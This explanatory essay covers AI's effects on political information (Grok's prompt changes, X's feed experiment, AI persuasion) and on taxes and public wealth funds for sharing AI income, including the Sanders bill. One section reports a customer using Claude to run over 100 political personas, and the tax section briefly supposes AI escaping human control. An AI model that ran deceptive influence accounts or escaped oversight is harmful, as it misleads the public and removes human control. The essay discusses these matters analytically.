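In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Someone evidently wanted Grok to discuss the subject. Musk had made similar claims himself, but there is no public proof that he knew about the change. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI gave that instruction deliberately because it wanted a blunter chatbot, but the praise for Hitler was an error, and the company apologised.

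Google made a comparable mistake in 2024, when it tried to make the people in Gemini's pictures more diverse and Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Waight and colleagues cite both Grok's instructions and Gemini's pictures as examples of developers' direct control. In each case users noticed within days because the results were so strange. A company that slightly changed which experts its chatbot quoted would be much harder to catch.

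Governments can also pressure developers in the name of neutrality. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that should not influence answers. The order covers only government purchases, but it could affect other customers too, because a developer may prefer to train one model for everyone. The order also lets suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing their models' instructions or test results, which could help outsiders detect steering of any kind.

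People disagree about what makes an AI model's answer neutral. If someone asks whether a tax cut would pay for itself, a model could report what most economists think, give both parties' views equal space, or decline to judge. Supporters of each approach could call it neutral. A rule against bias therefore gives power to whoever decides which answers are biased, even if that person is sincere.

### What control of a feed can do

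Many people see political information they didn't ask for because a platform shows it to them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this selection matters. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks with either posts chosen by the algorithm or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Nearly 5,000 people completed the experiment.

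About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Of these, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties did not measurably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithms off, found no political effects. A law that gave users the right to turn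 an algorithm off might therefore do little for people who had used it for years.

The experiment does not show that Musk, who owned X by then, designed the algorithm to favour conservatives. Another study found that the feed already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before he bought the company. The people whose views changed were also an unusual group of about 1,200 who had avoided X's default setting. The result still matters for AI because Musk's companies now control both the feed and a chatbot that answers questions in it.

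### Access to news that nobody seeks

Information can be available and still have little effect. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some students free software to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news, for example by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Access without this encouragement changed very little.

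This is one reason to doubt that competition between chatbots would defeat censorship. People in China could in principle use software to reach a foreign chatbot, but they would have to want to, and then think to ask about politics. An assistant that brought up important news without being asked might work more like Chen and Yang's quizzes. The company that runs the assistant would decide whether it brought up news, and which news.

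The students also passed on little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens had access to the open internet.

### If elites could choose public opinion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to ask what political elites would do if AI made persuasion much cheaper. There are two possible policies, and an elite needs at least half the public on its side to carry one out. The policy it prefers can change from one period to the next. It can move public opinion at a cost, which rises faster than the size of the change:

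cost = k × (change in support)²

Kunievsky uses this formula for his numerical examples. Cheaper persuasion means a smaller k.

Suppose k is 100 and getting its preferred policy is worth 4 to the elite. The public supports policy 1 by 60% to 40%. The elite also wants policy 1 today, but has a 50% chance of wanting policy 2 tomorrow. If it does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to shift 10% of the public tomorrow at a cost of 100 × 0.1² = 1, so its expected cost is 0.5. If it instead reduces support to 55% today, it spends 0.25 now and has a 50% chance of spending another 0.25 tomorrow. Its expected cost is then 0.375, so it gains by weakening a majority that agrees with it.

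Kunievsky finds that, with a single elite, public opinion never moves away from an even split and usually moves towards one. An evenly divided public is the easiest to steer, and easier persuasion speeds up the shift.

Today's elite has a reason to build a large majority for its policy if a rival elite will govern tomorrow and always wants the opposite policy. If support for policy 1 is 60%, the rival can overturn it at a cost of 1. At 70% support, overturning it would cost the rival 4, as much as the policy is worth. If persuasion becomes cheaper and k falls to 25, today's elite needs 90% support to be safe, and if k falls below 16, even unanimous support is not enough. In Kunievsky's simulations, rivals with very cheap persuasion both push the public towards an even split.

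In Kunievsky's model, "polarization" means only that the public is evenly divided, which is possible without hostility between the two sides. The model leaves out the harm that division does, as he acknowledges. It also leaves out independent journalists and citizens who resist persuasion. Its least realistic assumption is that opinion stays where an elite leaves it. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect disappeared within months, so an elite would have to keep paying for persuasion just to hold opinion in place. The model is useful as a warning that elites with good persuasion tools might not want everyone to agree with them.

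### Accounts run by AI

People can also use AI to make an opinion look more popular than it is, by running many social media accounts that appear to belong to different people. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found a network of 1,140 accounts on Twitter that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's refusals. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a customer had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments for the accounts and decided when they should like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

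These cases prove that such networks exist but provide little evidence that they change opinions. The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers find careless operators more easily than skilled ones. Even a network that convinced no one could affect chatbots if its posts ended up in training data. Most of the documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state media came from sites with no known link to the government or the press, so official wording already spreads well beyond its source.

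### Could AI make propaganda harder?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can put the same question to a competing chatbot in seconds. This protects people well against an owner who steers one chatbot, as long as several independent companies offer them, but it does little against distortions that all the chatbots learn from the same web pages. Messing found that models from different companies all favoured China's government more in Chinese.

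AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model tried to change their minds with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. The effect was more durable than most of the political persuasion in the experiments on AI, perhaps because the model could answer each person's reasons. But people had to agree to the conversation, and the company or government running the model would choose which beliefs to correct.

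The strongest point in AI's favour is that many people have poor alternatives. A farmer in Turkmenistan who asks a foreign chatbot about his government may get a more flattering answer in Turkmen than in English, but that answer could still be more honest than anything on state television. Waight and colleagues compared chatbots' answers in different languages, but not with the news people would otherwise get.

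To test whether AI helps public knowledge, researchers could give an assistant to randomly chosen people in some countries with free media and some with controlled media. After a year, they could test what people know about disputed events. If AI helps, people with the assistant should know more than those without it, especially where the press is least free. If their views instead moved closer to those of the assistant's owner or their own government, the pessimists would have a much better case.

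Regular audits could measure the danger that owners will slant a chatbot's answers. Outsiders would ask every major chatbot the same questions each month and check whether its answers changed after its company got a new owner, won a government contract or faced a political threat. Whether users left would also matter, because competition protects people from a biased chatbot only if they notice the bias and care enough to switch.

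## Which taxes and payments could share the income from AI?

If automation moved nearly all income to the owners of machines, a fairly low tax on those owners could keep most people from becoming poorer. Preserving most people's share of income would take a much higher tax, which owners would have more reason to avoid and oppose.

### Universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Whether it reduces inequality depends on how the government funds it. If a government gave every adult $1,000 a month and charged every adult $1,000 a month to fund it, nobody would be better off. If it taxed every income at the same rate instead, people with below-average incomes would gain and those with above-average incomes would lose.

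Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone, leaving aside its funding, does not change inequality. Adding the same amount to every income does leave the gaps between incomes as they were. But Growiec and colleagues measure inequality relative to average income, and in their equations that average includes the payment:

relative variance = V / (m + t)²

V is the variance of incomes before the payment (how widely they spread), m is their average, and t is the payment. Suppose two people have incomes of 20 and 180, and each receives 100 from outside the economy. Their relative variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16. The Gini coefficient halves from 0.4 to 0.2, although Growiec and colleagues expect only a slight change in a footnote to the paper. The mistake has little effect on the rest of the analysis, because any real UBI needs funding and they examine each tax together with the payment.

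A UBI also has to grow with the economy. If average income starts at $60,000 and rises by 10% a year, a fixed payment of $12,000 shrinks from 20% of average income to under 8% in ten years. Linking the payment to prices would preserve what it buys but not its share of income. Linking it to wages, as many countries do with state pensions, would cut it when wages fell, which is when people would need it most. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking it to output or capital instead, but expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

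### What cash trials have found

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of a guaranteed income from 2020 to 2023. In Texas and Illinois, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reported the first results on work in 2024. Recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments, and their participation in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. A later revision raised these estimates to about $2,000 and 3.9 points. Recipients therefore earned 13 to 18 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

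A German trial that began in 2021 paid 122 people living alone €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with about 1,580 others. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job, and only a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work. But the trial was too small to contradict the American one. If nine in ten people would have worked without the payments, a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect in the American trial.

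Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted combination of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on total employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any drop in people's willingness to work.

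These results make it unlikely that a modest UBI would cause people to give up work in large numbers. They are much less informative about an economy in which wages have collapsed. The trial payments lasted only three years and jobs still paid, so recipients had good reason to keep working. Outsiders provided the money, so nobody in the trials had to pay higher taxes. A thousand recipients spread over two states were too few to drive up rents, but payments to everyone might do so if cities did not build more homes. Alaska's payments are permanent and nearly universal, but they are far too small to live on.

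Once machines do most work, it would matter less whether a UBI discouraged people from working and more whether they could live well without jobs. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) favours equal payments without conditions. It accepts tying payments to work only if work benefits other people, for example through political stability, or if workers overlook some of its benefits to themselves. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) suspects that a UBI would do too little for people who lose their careers, and suggests subsidising work that people find meaningful but that pays little or nothing today. The trials cannot settle this, because their recipients lived among people who mostly had jobs.

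### How high would the tax have to be?

In the example from the section on automation and income, output rose from 100 to 300 while wages fell to zero. The richest tenth received 270 of the capital income and everyone else received 30, down from 49 before automation. Suppose the government now taxes all capital income at a rate r and pays the money out equally. The majority pays tax on its 30 but receives nine tenths of the payments:

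majority's income = 30(1 − r) + 0.9 × 300r = 30 + 240r

Bringing the majority's income back to 49 requires a rate r of about 8%. The richest tenth would still have 251, almost five times its original 51. Restoring the majority's former 49% share of output would take an income of 147 and a rate of about 49%.

The cost of the first goal depends on growth, while the cost of the second does not:

| Output, with no wages | Majority's income before the tax | Rate that restores 49 | Rate that restores a 49% share |
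|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 49% | 49% |
| 200 | 20 | 18% | 49% |
| 300 | 30 | 8% | 49% |
| 490 | 49 | 0% | 49% |

Even the modest goal would be expensive if machines replaced workers without producing much more than the workers had. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore analyses several combinations of productivity growth, job losses and a higher share of income going to capital, instead of relying on one forecast.

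These rates cover only the payments. A government that had lost its taxes on wages would also have to pay for schools, courts and hospitals. If those cost 24, as in the earlier example of a shrinking tax base, they would take another 8% of an output of 300.

### What to tax

A government could tax capital in general or something more specific, such as the chips that run AI. Growiec and colleagues compare most of these options:

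| Policy | What it taxes | How people might avoid it | Does the base grow with the economy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Income from productive assets, or their value | Moving assets or profits abroad, or understating their value | Yes, and faster than the economy if labour's share falls |
| Compute or robot tax | Chips, data centres and robots | Building them abroad | Yes, while hardware limits production |
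| Token tax | Use of AI models | Under-reporting, or running an open-weight model privately | Disputed |
| Land tax | Land, without the buildings on it | Hardly possible, though owners can dispute valuations | Slowly, unless land becomes much scarcer |
| Energy tax | Electricity and fuel | Moving data centres abroad or using less energy | Yes, unless efficiency improves faster than use |
| Consumption tax | What people buy | Unreported sales, buying abroad or saving instead of spending | Yes, while people consume most output |
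| Auctioned permits | The right to build compute or robots | Building secretly or outside the countries that require permits | Yes, while the limit on building makes permits valuable |

Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad and a tax does not reduce its supply. But Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, put the income from all natural resources at less than 5% of the total. In the example, 5% of 300 is 15, so even a tax that took all of this income would raise less than the 24 from the 8% capital tax. Land might earn a larger share if data centres and factories competed for it, but Trammell and Patel expect a large increase to take a long time.

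An energy tax is easy to administer because utilities already meter electricity, but it would fall on homes and hospitals as well as AI developers unless the government exempted them. A developer that used half as much electricity for each answer would pay half as much tax per answer. If use did not grow to compensate, this would help the environment but reduce revenue.

A robot tax could also remove the tax system's bias toward machines. The clerk in the earlier example cost her employer $10,000 in payroll tax and insurance that a machine would not. Taxing the machine $10,000 would remove its advantage, but so would abolishing the charges on her pay and raising the money elsewhere. OpenAI called for robot taxes in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing machines used in production discourages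 investment, so they would avoid such taxes while better ones are available.

### Would a token tax last?

A token tax charges for AI use according to how much text or data the models process. Irwin, Wu and Barez's *Position* proposes adding a percentage to the developer's bill. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to each $1 of use. The country where the customer lives would receive the money, so Greece or Argentina could tax AI even if every data centre were abroad. The tax would apply only to large AI companies and only to final consumption, so a company that used a chatbot in its business would not pay.

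Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax might at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since fewer people own AI software than own capital in general. In the long run of their model, however, almost no income goes to software, so a token tax redistributes almost nothing, while a capital tax still has income to tax because hardware stays scarce. This holds whether or not people remain necessary for some work.

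The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because under full automation part of the income would still go to software if hardware grew as fast as cognitive work. The AI tax Growiec and colleagues analyse also differs from the one Irwin and colleagues propose. A customer's bill pays for chips as well as software, so a tax set as a percentage of the bill would still tax income from hardware even if software became free.

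A more serious problem is that the token tax exempts business use. An insurer that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would owe no token tax on that AI, because it is a business expense. The proposal would therefore not remove the tax advantage of replacing workers, although Irwin and colleagues propose it partly for that purpose. Taxing business use would address this, but it would also raise the cost of everything businesses make with AI, including new AI systems.

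Falling prices could also reduce the revenue. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a developer that halved the computation needed to produce the same tokens would halve its computation tax but not its token tax. But a percentage tax on the bill falls whenever the price does. A 10% tax would have raised $1 per million input tokens at o3's price in early 2025, and 12.5 cents at GPT-5's price that August. Charging a fixed amount per token would solve this, though it would raise the prices of the cheapest models by the largest percentage.

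Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies count the tokens to stop developers from under-reporting use. If the count were unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two steps. Google would also be counting its own tokens, because it owns both the cloud and the model. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would escape the count unless governments registered and monitored advanced chips.

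### Consumption taxes first, capital taxes later

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages of automation. In the first, people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is then:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when labour's share is 60% to less than 10% when it is 10%.

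Korinek and Lockwood would replace much of this revenue with a tax on consumption, because it does not reduce the reward for saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 today or invest it and have $110 next year. With a 25% tax on purchases, she can buy goods worth $80 now or $88 next year, so waiting still gives her 10% more. If the government instead took half of investment income, waiting would give her only 5% more. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that raising all of today's US tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5%.

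Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of their income. If the government pays out the revenue equally and rich people spend much more in total, poor people get back more than they pay. But owners don't pay the tax on income they save. Suppose the richest tenth in the example spends half its income and everyone else spends all of theirs. To let the majority buy as much as it could before automation, the tax would have to take about 16% of spending, twice the rate of the capital tax.

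If the richest tenth spent only a tenth of its income, no consumption tax would be enough. People would buy only 57 of the 300, and the rest would go into building more machines. Even the best tax rate would leave the majority with goods worth about 39. This is close to Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. That could happen if a few owners who already had everything they wanted kept reinvesting, or if the AI pursued aims of its own. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

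Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. The tax applies to both the capital and its return, so if capital earned 20% a year, a 4% tax would take roughly a quarter of that income. Another common assumption about preferences is that people who expect to be much richer later want more of the gains now. Under that assumption, the best rate rises to about 11%, which would take almost two thirds of the income.

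Weinzierl doubts that governments need to wait. Most countries already tax dividends, corporate profits and gains on shares, partly because voters would not accept a system that left owners untaxed. Losing some investment to such taxes also matters less if output is abundant. He raises a harder problem for the second stage, which is that AI may not let people tax it if it has escaped their control. A capital tax could share the income from AI that people still govern, but it could not bring AI that has escaped back under their control.

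### Permits for compute and robots

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, proposes charging companies for machines before they build them. This proposal, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Growiec and colleagues, the United States, China and other countries would limit the total production of compute and robots and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies would bid for tradable permits to build, and the revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend".

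The limit on production gives the permits their value. If a robot costs $50,000 to build and will earn its owner $90,000 in today's money after running costs, a company would pay up to $40,000 for the right to build it. Without a limit, companies would keep building robots until competition removed most of that profit, and the permits would be worth little. Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as a tax on hardware combined with a UBI. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay in advance and inspectors watch the zones. But if companies bought each permit only once, revenue would fall if they built fewer robots.

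In the scenario, the dividend for each American adult starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million a year by 2035, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Paying about 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion in 2032, more than twice today's federal revenue, and $270 trillion a year by 2035, about two and a half times today's world output. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe growth of around 85% a year by 2032–33 even with the limits, and only 8% of Americans still in work by 2036–37. Without such growth, permits could still raise money, but far less.

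Plan A also depends on rival governments agreeing to limit their own industries and on inspectors finding secret factories. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the people who proposed it put the chance of it or something similar happening at 5–20%. A single country could auction permits without an agreement, but companies could respond by building elsewhere.

### Capital flight, investment and repeal

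Owners can respond to a tax by moving their investments. Suppose a data centre earns a return of 8% a year at home and would earn 7% in a country without the tax. If the government takes 8% of the income, the owner keeps a return of about 7.4% and stays. If it takes 49%, the owner keeps about 4% and leaves. A chip company that earns 30% because it has few competitors would still keep more than 15% after the 49% tax. This is why Korinek and Lockwood favour heavy taxes on rents, meaning profits above what it takes to attract the investment. In practice, tax officials may struggle to tell such profits from the reward for taking a large risk.

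Owners could also keep their machines where they are and report the income elsewhere. If the richest tenth in the example hid half its income, the tax rate needed to bring the majority back to 49 would double to 16%, and restoring the majority's former share would take a rate of 99%. A government could therefore reach the first goal despite a good deal of evasion, but it would have to find nearly all the income to reach the second.

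Growiec and colleagues think a large UBI would probably require international coordination to stop capital from moving abroad. They cite Benzell and Ye's *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), which models the effects across several regions. But a country can act alone by taxing companies according to where their customers are. Anthropic's published policy ideas include a proposal from the tax scholar David Gamage to treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and divide its profit by the location of sales. If a developer made a fifth of its sales in France, France would tax a fifth of its worldwide profit, and moving a data centre to Ireland would not change the tax it owed France.

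Foreign governments may retaliate against countries that tax their companies. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies. They suggest that countries act in groups, such as the European Union, whose market companies can't easily abandon. The United States would be in a stronger position than most countries because many of the leading developers are already there.

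Taxes that owners cannot avoid may still slow growth. In a pessimistic case, capital earns 10% a year, owners reinvest everything they keep, and everyone else spends everything. An 8% tax on that income reduces growth from 10% to 9.2%, and a 49% tax reduces it to 5.1%. The majority starts out three times as rich under the higher tax, but after about 29 years it would be richer under the lower one. The actual loss of growth would probably be smaller, because governments and ordinary households can invest too. A tax that takes only rents would also do less harm. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the 8% tax slows growth fairly little, while the case for the 49% tax depends much more on how people weigh equality and the near future against growth.

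The tax must also survive politically. After subtracting the payments it receives, the richest tenth loses 19 a year under the 8% tax and 117 under the 49% tax, so it would gain about six times as much from repealing the higher one. People without jobs would be most of the electorate, and a payment that reaches every voter is hard to abolish openly. A government could instead let the payment fall behind the economy by raising it a little less each year than the economy grows.

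Governments can cut even a popular payment. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the year's dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000, to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that people have more control if they own capital, directly or through a public fund, than if they only receive a UBI. But Alaska's dividend came from a state-owned fund, and the governor could override any right residents had to the money.

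## Would broad ownership of AI share the gains better, at home and abroad?

A public fund that owned part of the economy's capital could pay people as much as a tax on capital would, and it might be harder to abolish. But whoever voted the fund's shares would gain power over AI companies.

### Ways to give everyone capital

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, or a right to the income from them. Growiec and colleagues note that it would also work as insurance. Nobody knows how much AI companies will earn, but under UBC everyone would already own part of them if they earned a great deal.

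One form of broad ownership is an individual investment account. Under a 2025 law, the US government offers each American child born from 2025 to 2028 a $1,000 deposit in a "Trump Account" invested in American shares. At a return of 7% a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Accounts meant to replace wages would need much larger deposits.

A government could instead hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund and pay everyone from the fund's income. If the government buys the shares at the market price, it redistributes little at first, because taxpayers pay what the shares are worth. It could also require companies to hand over shares. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Garman in which large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend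 on its domestic sales, so it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

Sam Altman made a similar proposal in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would give 2.5% of their value each year to an American Equity Fund, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. He estimated that within a decade the fund could distribute about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults. If a company gave up 2.5% of its shares each year, its original owners would have half of it left after about 27 years.

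Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments. Growiec and colleagues agree that UBC would do little about inequality if people could sell their holdings. In 1992, Russia gave citizens saleable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with many of the best companies, partly through rigged auctions in later years. A 1971 US law gave Alaska Native people shares in new regional corporations but barred them from selling the shares. Congress later extended the ban indefinitely, unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. But such a ban also stops people from selling shares to pay for urgent needs, such as an operation.

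### The same payouts with different rights

In the earlier example, full automation cut the majority's income from 49 to 30. If a public fund took a share of everyone's capital and paid out the income equally, the majority would receive exactly what it would from a capital tax at the same percentage. A fund with about 8% of all capital would therefore return the majority to 49, and a fund with about 49% would restore its former share of output. The differences lie elsewhere:

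| | Capital tax | Public fund | Individual holdings that nobody can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes the shares | Existing owners | The fund's managers | Citizens, or managers they choose |
| When a new company appears | The tax applies automatically | The fund has to acquire shares in it | Citizens have to receive shares in it |
| How a government could end the payments | Cut the tax rate | Sell the shares or divert the income | Take people's property, probably with compensation |

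Growiec and colleagues argue that UBC payments would grow with the capital stock, while a government has to decide to raise a UBI. But the payments would keep up with the capital stock only if the fund kept its share of capital. Suppose companies earn 10% a year and pay it all out as dividends. Private owners invest their dividends in new companies, while the fund pays its dividends to the public. After 20 years, private capital is almost seven times as large, and the fund's has not grown. A fund that started with 49% of all capital now has about an eighth. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest some of its income or receive shares in each new company.

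Votes matter little for a fund with 8% of each company, but a fund with 49% would nearly control them all. A fund could hold non-voting shares instead and still pay people the same amount.

### What the Sanders bill would do

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would transfer half the ownership of the leading AI companies to a public fund. Sanders wants the public to have both the financial gains and the voting power that come with that stake.

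The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The bill therefore applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, the cloud companies and even fairly small robot makers.

Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10% would own 5%. The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including those that give founders extra votes, so Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, would hold about 25%.

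Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google could not keep its models in the same company as its search advertising. But chips, data centres and models all count as AI businesses, so one company could still own all three.

A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allow. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they choose could pursue these goals even at the expense of the company's financial interests.

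Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). His arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people. But the bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, and divide the money between cash and services such as health care, education and housing, so the payment is not guaranteed.

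The source of the cash is also unclear, because most AI companies pay small dividends or none. If the fund's shares paid dividends of 0.5% a year, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. To pay more, the commission would have to use its votes to demand higher dividends, because the bill bars any payment that would require selling shares.

The bill has made little progress. Sanders had no official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed him as the only sponsor in August. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

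Some form of public ownership has broader support. Vice President JD Vance said President Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Fortune reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts.

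In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which would start with donated shares, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's 2021 plan would have taxed all large companies and landowners, whereas the size of a fund built on donations depends on how much donors choose to give. Anthropic also included a sovereign wealth fund in its October 2025 policy ideas, more as a topic for discussion than as a plan. Sanders's bill cites both companies as supporters of such funds, but neither company proposed giving up half its shares.

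### The case against taking half

The most serious objection is that the bill would give politicians power over every major AI company at once. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write every list of candidates, and four loyal commissioners could control half the votes at each company. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could have asked such a commission to press the company to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

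The bill partly protects against this by letting the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court has weakened similar protections at other agencies since 2020. Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) points to Russia, where Vladimir Putin has drained the national wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, though it accepts that an American fund is unlikely to be abused so badly.

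The commission would also have a conflict of interest. Sanders wants it to be able to slow AI down. If a pause in development halved the companies' share prices, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500, and voters might blame the commission.

American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that a single owner with directors at competing companies could help them coordinate, and doubts that the bill's ban on this is enforceable. But coordination could also be useful. In the earlier example of the race, companies A and B both continue because neither wants to stop alone, but an owner with half of each would prefer both to stop. The commission could arrange this only if courts did not treat a joint slowdown as "competitive conduct", which the bill forbids it to coordinate.

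Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat many companies that move as American, for instance if their former shareholders still own more than half of the new company. But it could not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

It would also discourage investment in the United States. Sanders calls the transfer a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued shares to new investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Investors would therefore demand roughly twice as many shares for their money. A company could avoid this by borrowing or investing its own profits, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. An 8% stake without votes would greatly reduce all these problems, though it would give the public no say in how companies develop AI.

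### What the poll asked

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found strong support for the proposal among 1,690 American adults. Half saw a question about a bill from "a Senator" that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported it. The other half saw the same question with Sanders's name, and 64% supported it. With about 850 people in each group, the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

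The question's wording probably increased support. "Owned by the American public" sounds better than "controlled by presidential appointees", and the question mentioned no costs. It also offered no "not sure" option. When the same survey asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose "not sure".

Support was lower in a poll with a different format. In July, Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of seven AI policies and let them tick any they would ask for. Only 39.9% chose the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). People may support a proposal when asked about it directly without caring enough to ask for it.

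### What Norway and Alaska show

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models. Schena (2026) warns that an American AI fund would require many hard choices, and these two funds made very different ones:

| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | All of the state's net income from oil and gas | At least 25% of royalties and similar income from minerals, including oil |
| Withdrawals | About 3% of the fund a year on average | 5% a year of the fund's average value over earlier years |
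| Use of the money | The national budget | The state budget and a cash dividend |
| Main protection | A spending guideline that most parties accept | A constitutional ban on spending the principal |
| Where it invests | Only abroad | In the United States and abroad |
| Size | Over $1.7 trillion, or $300,000 a person | About $86 billion, or over $110,000 a person |

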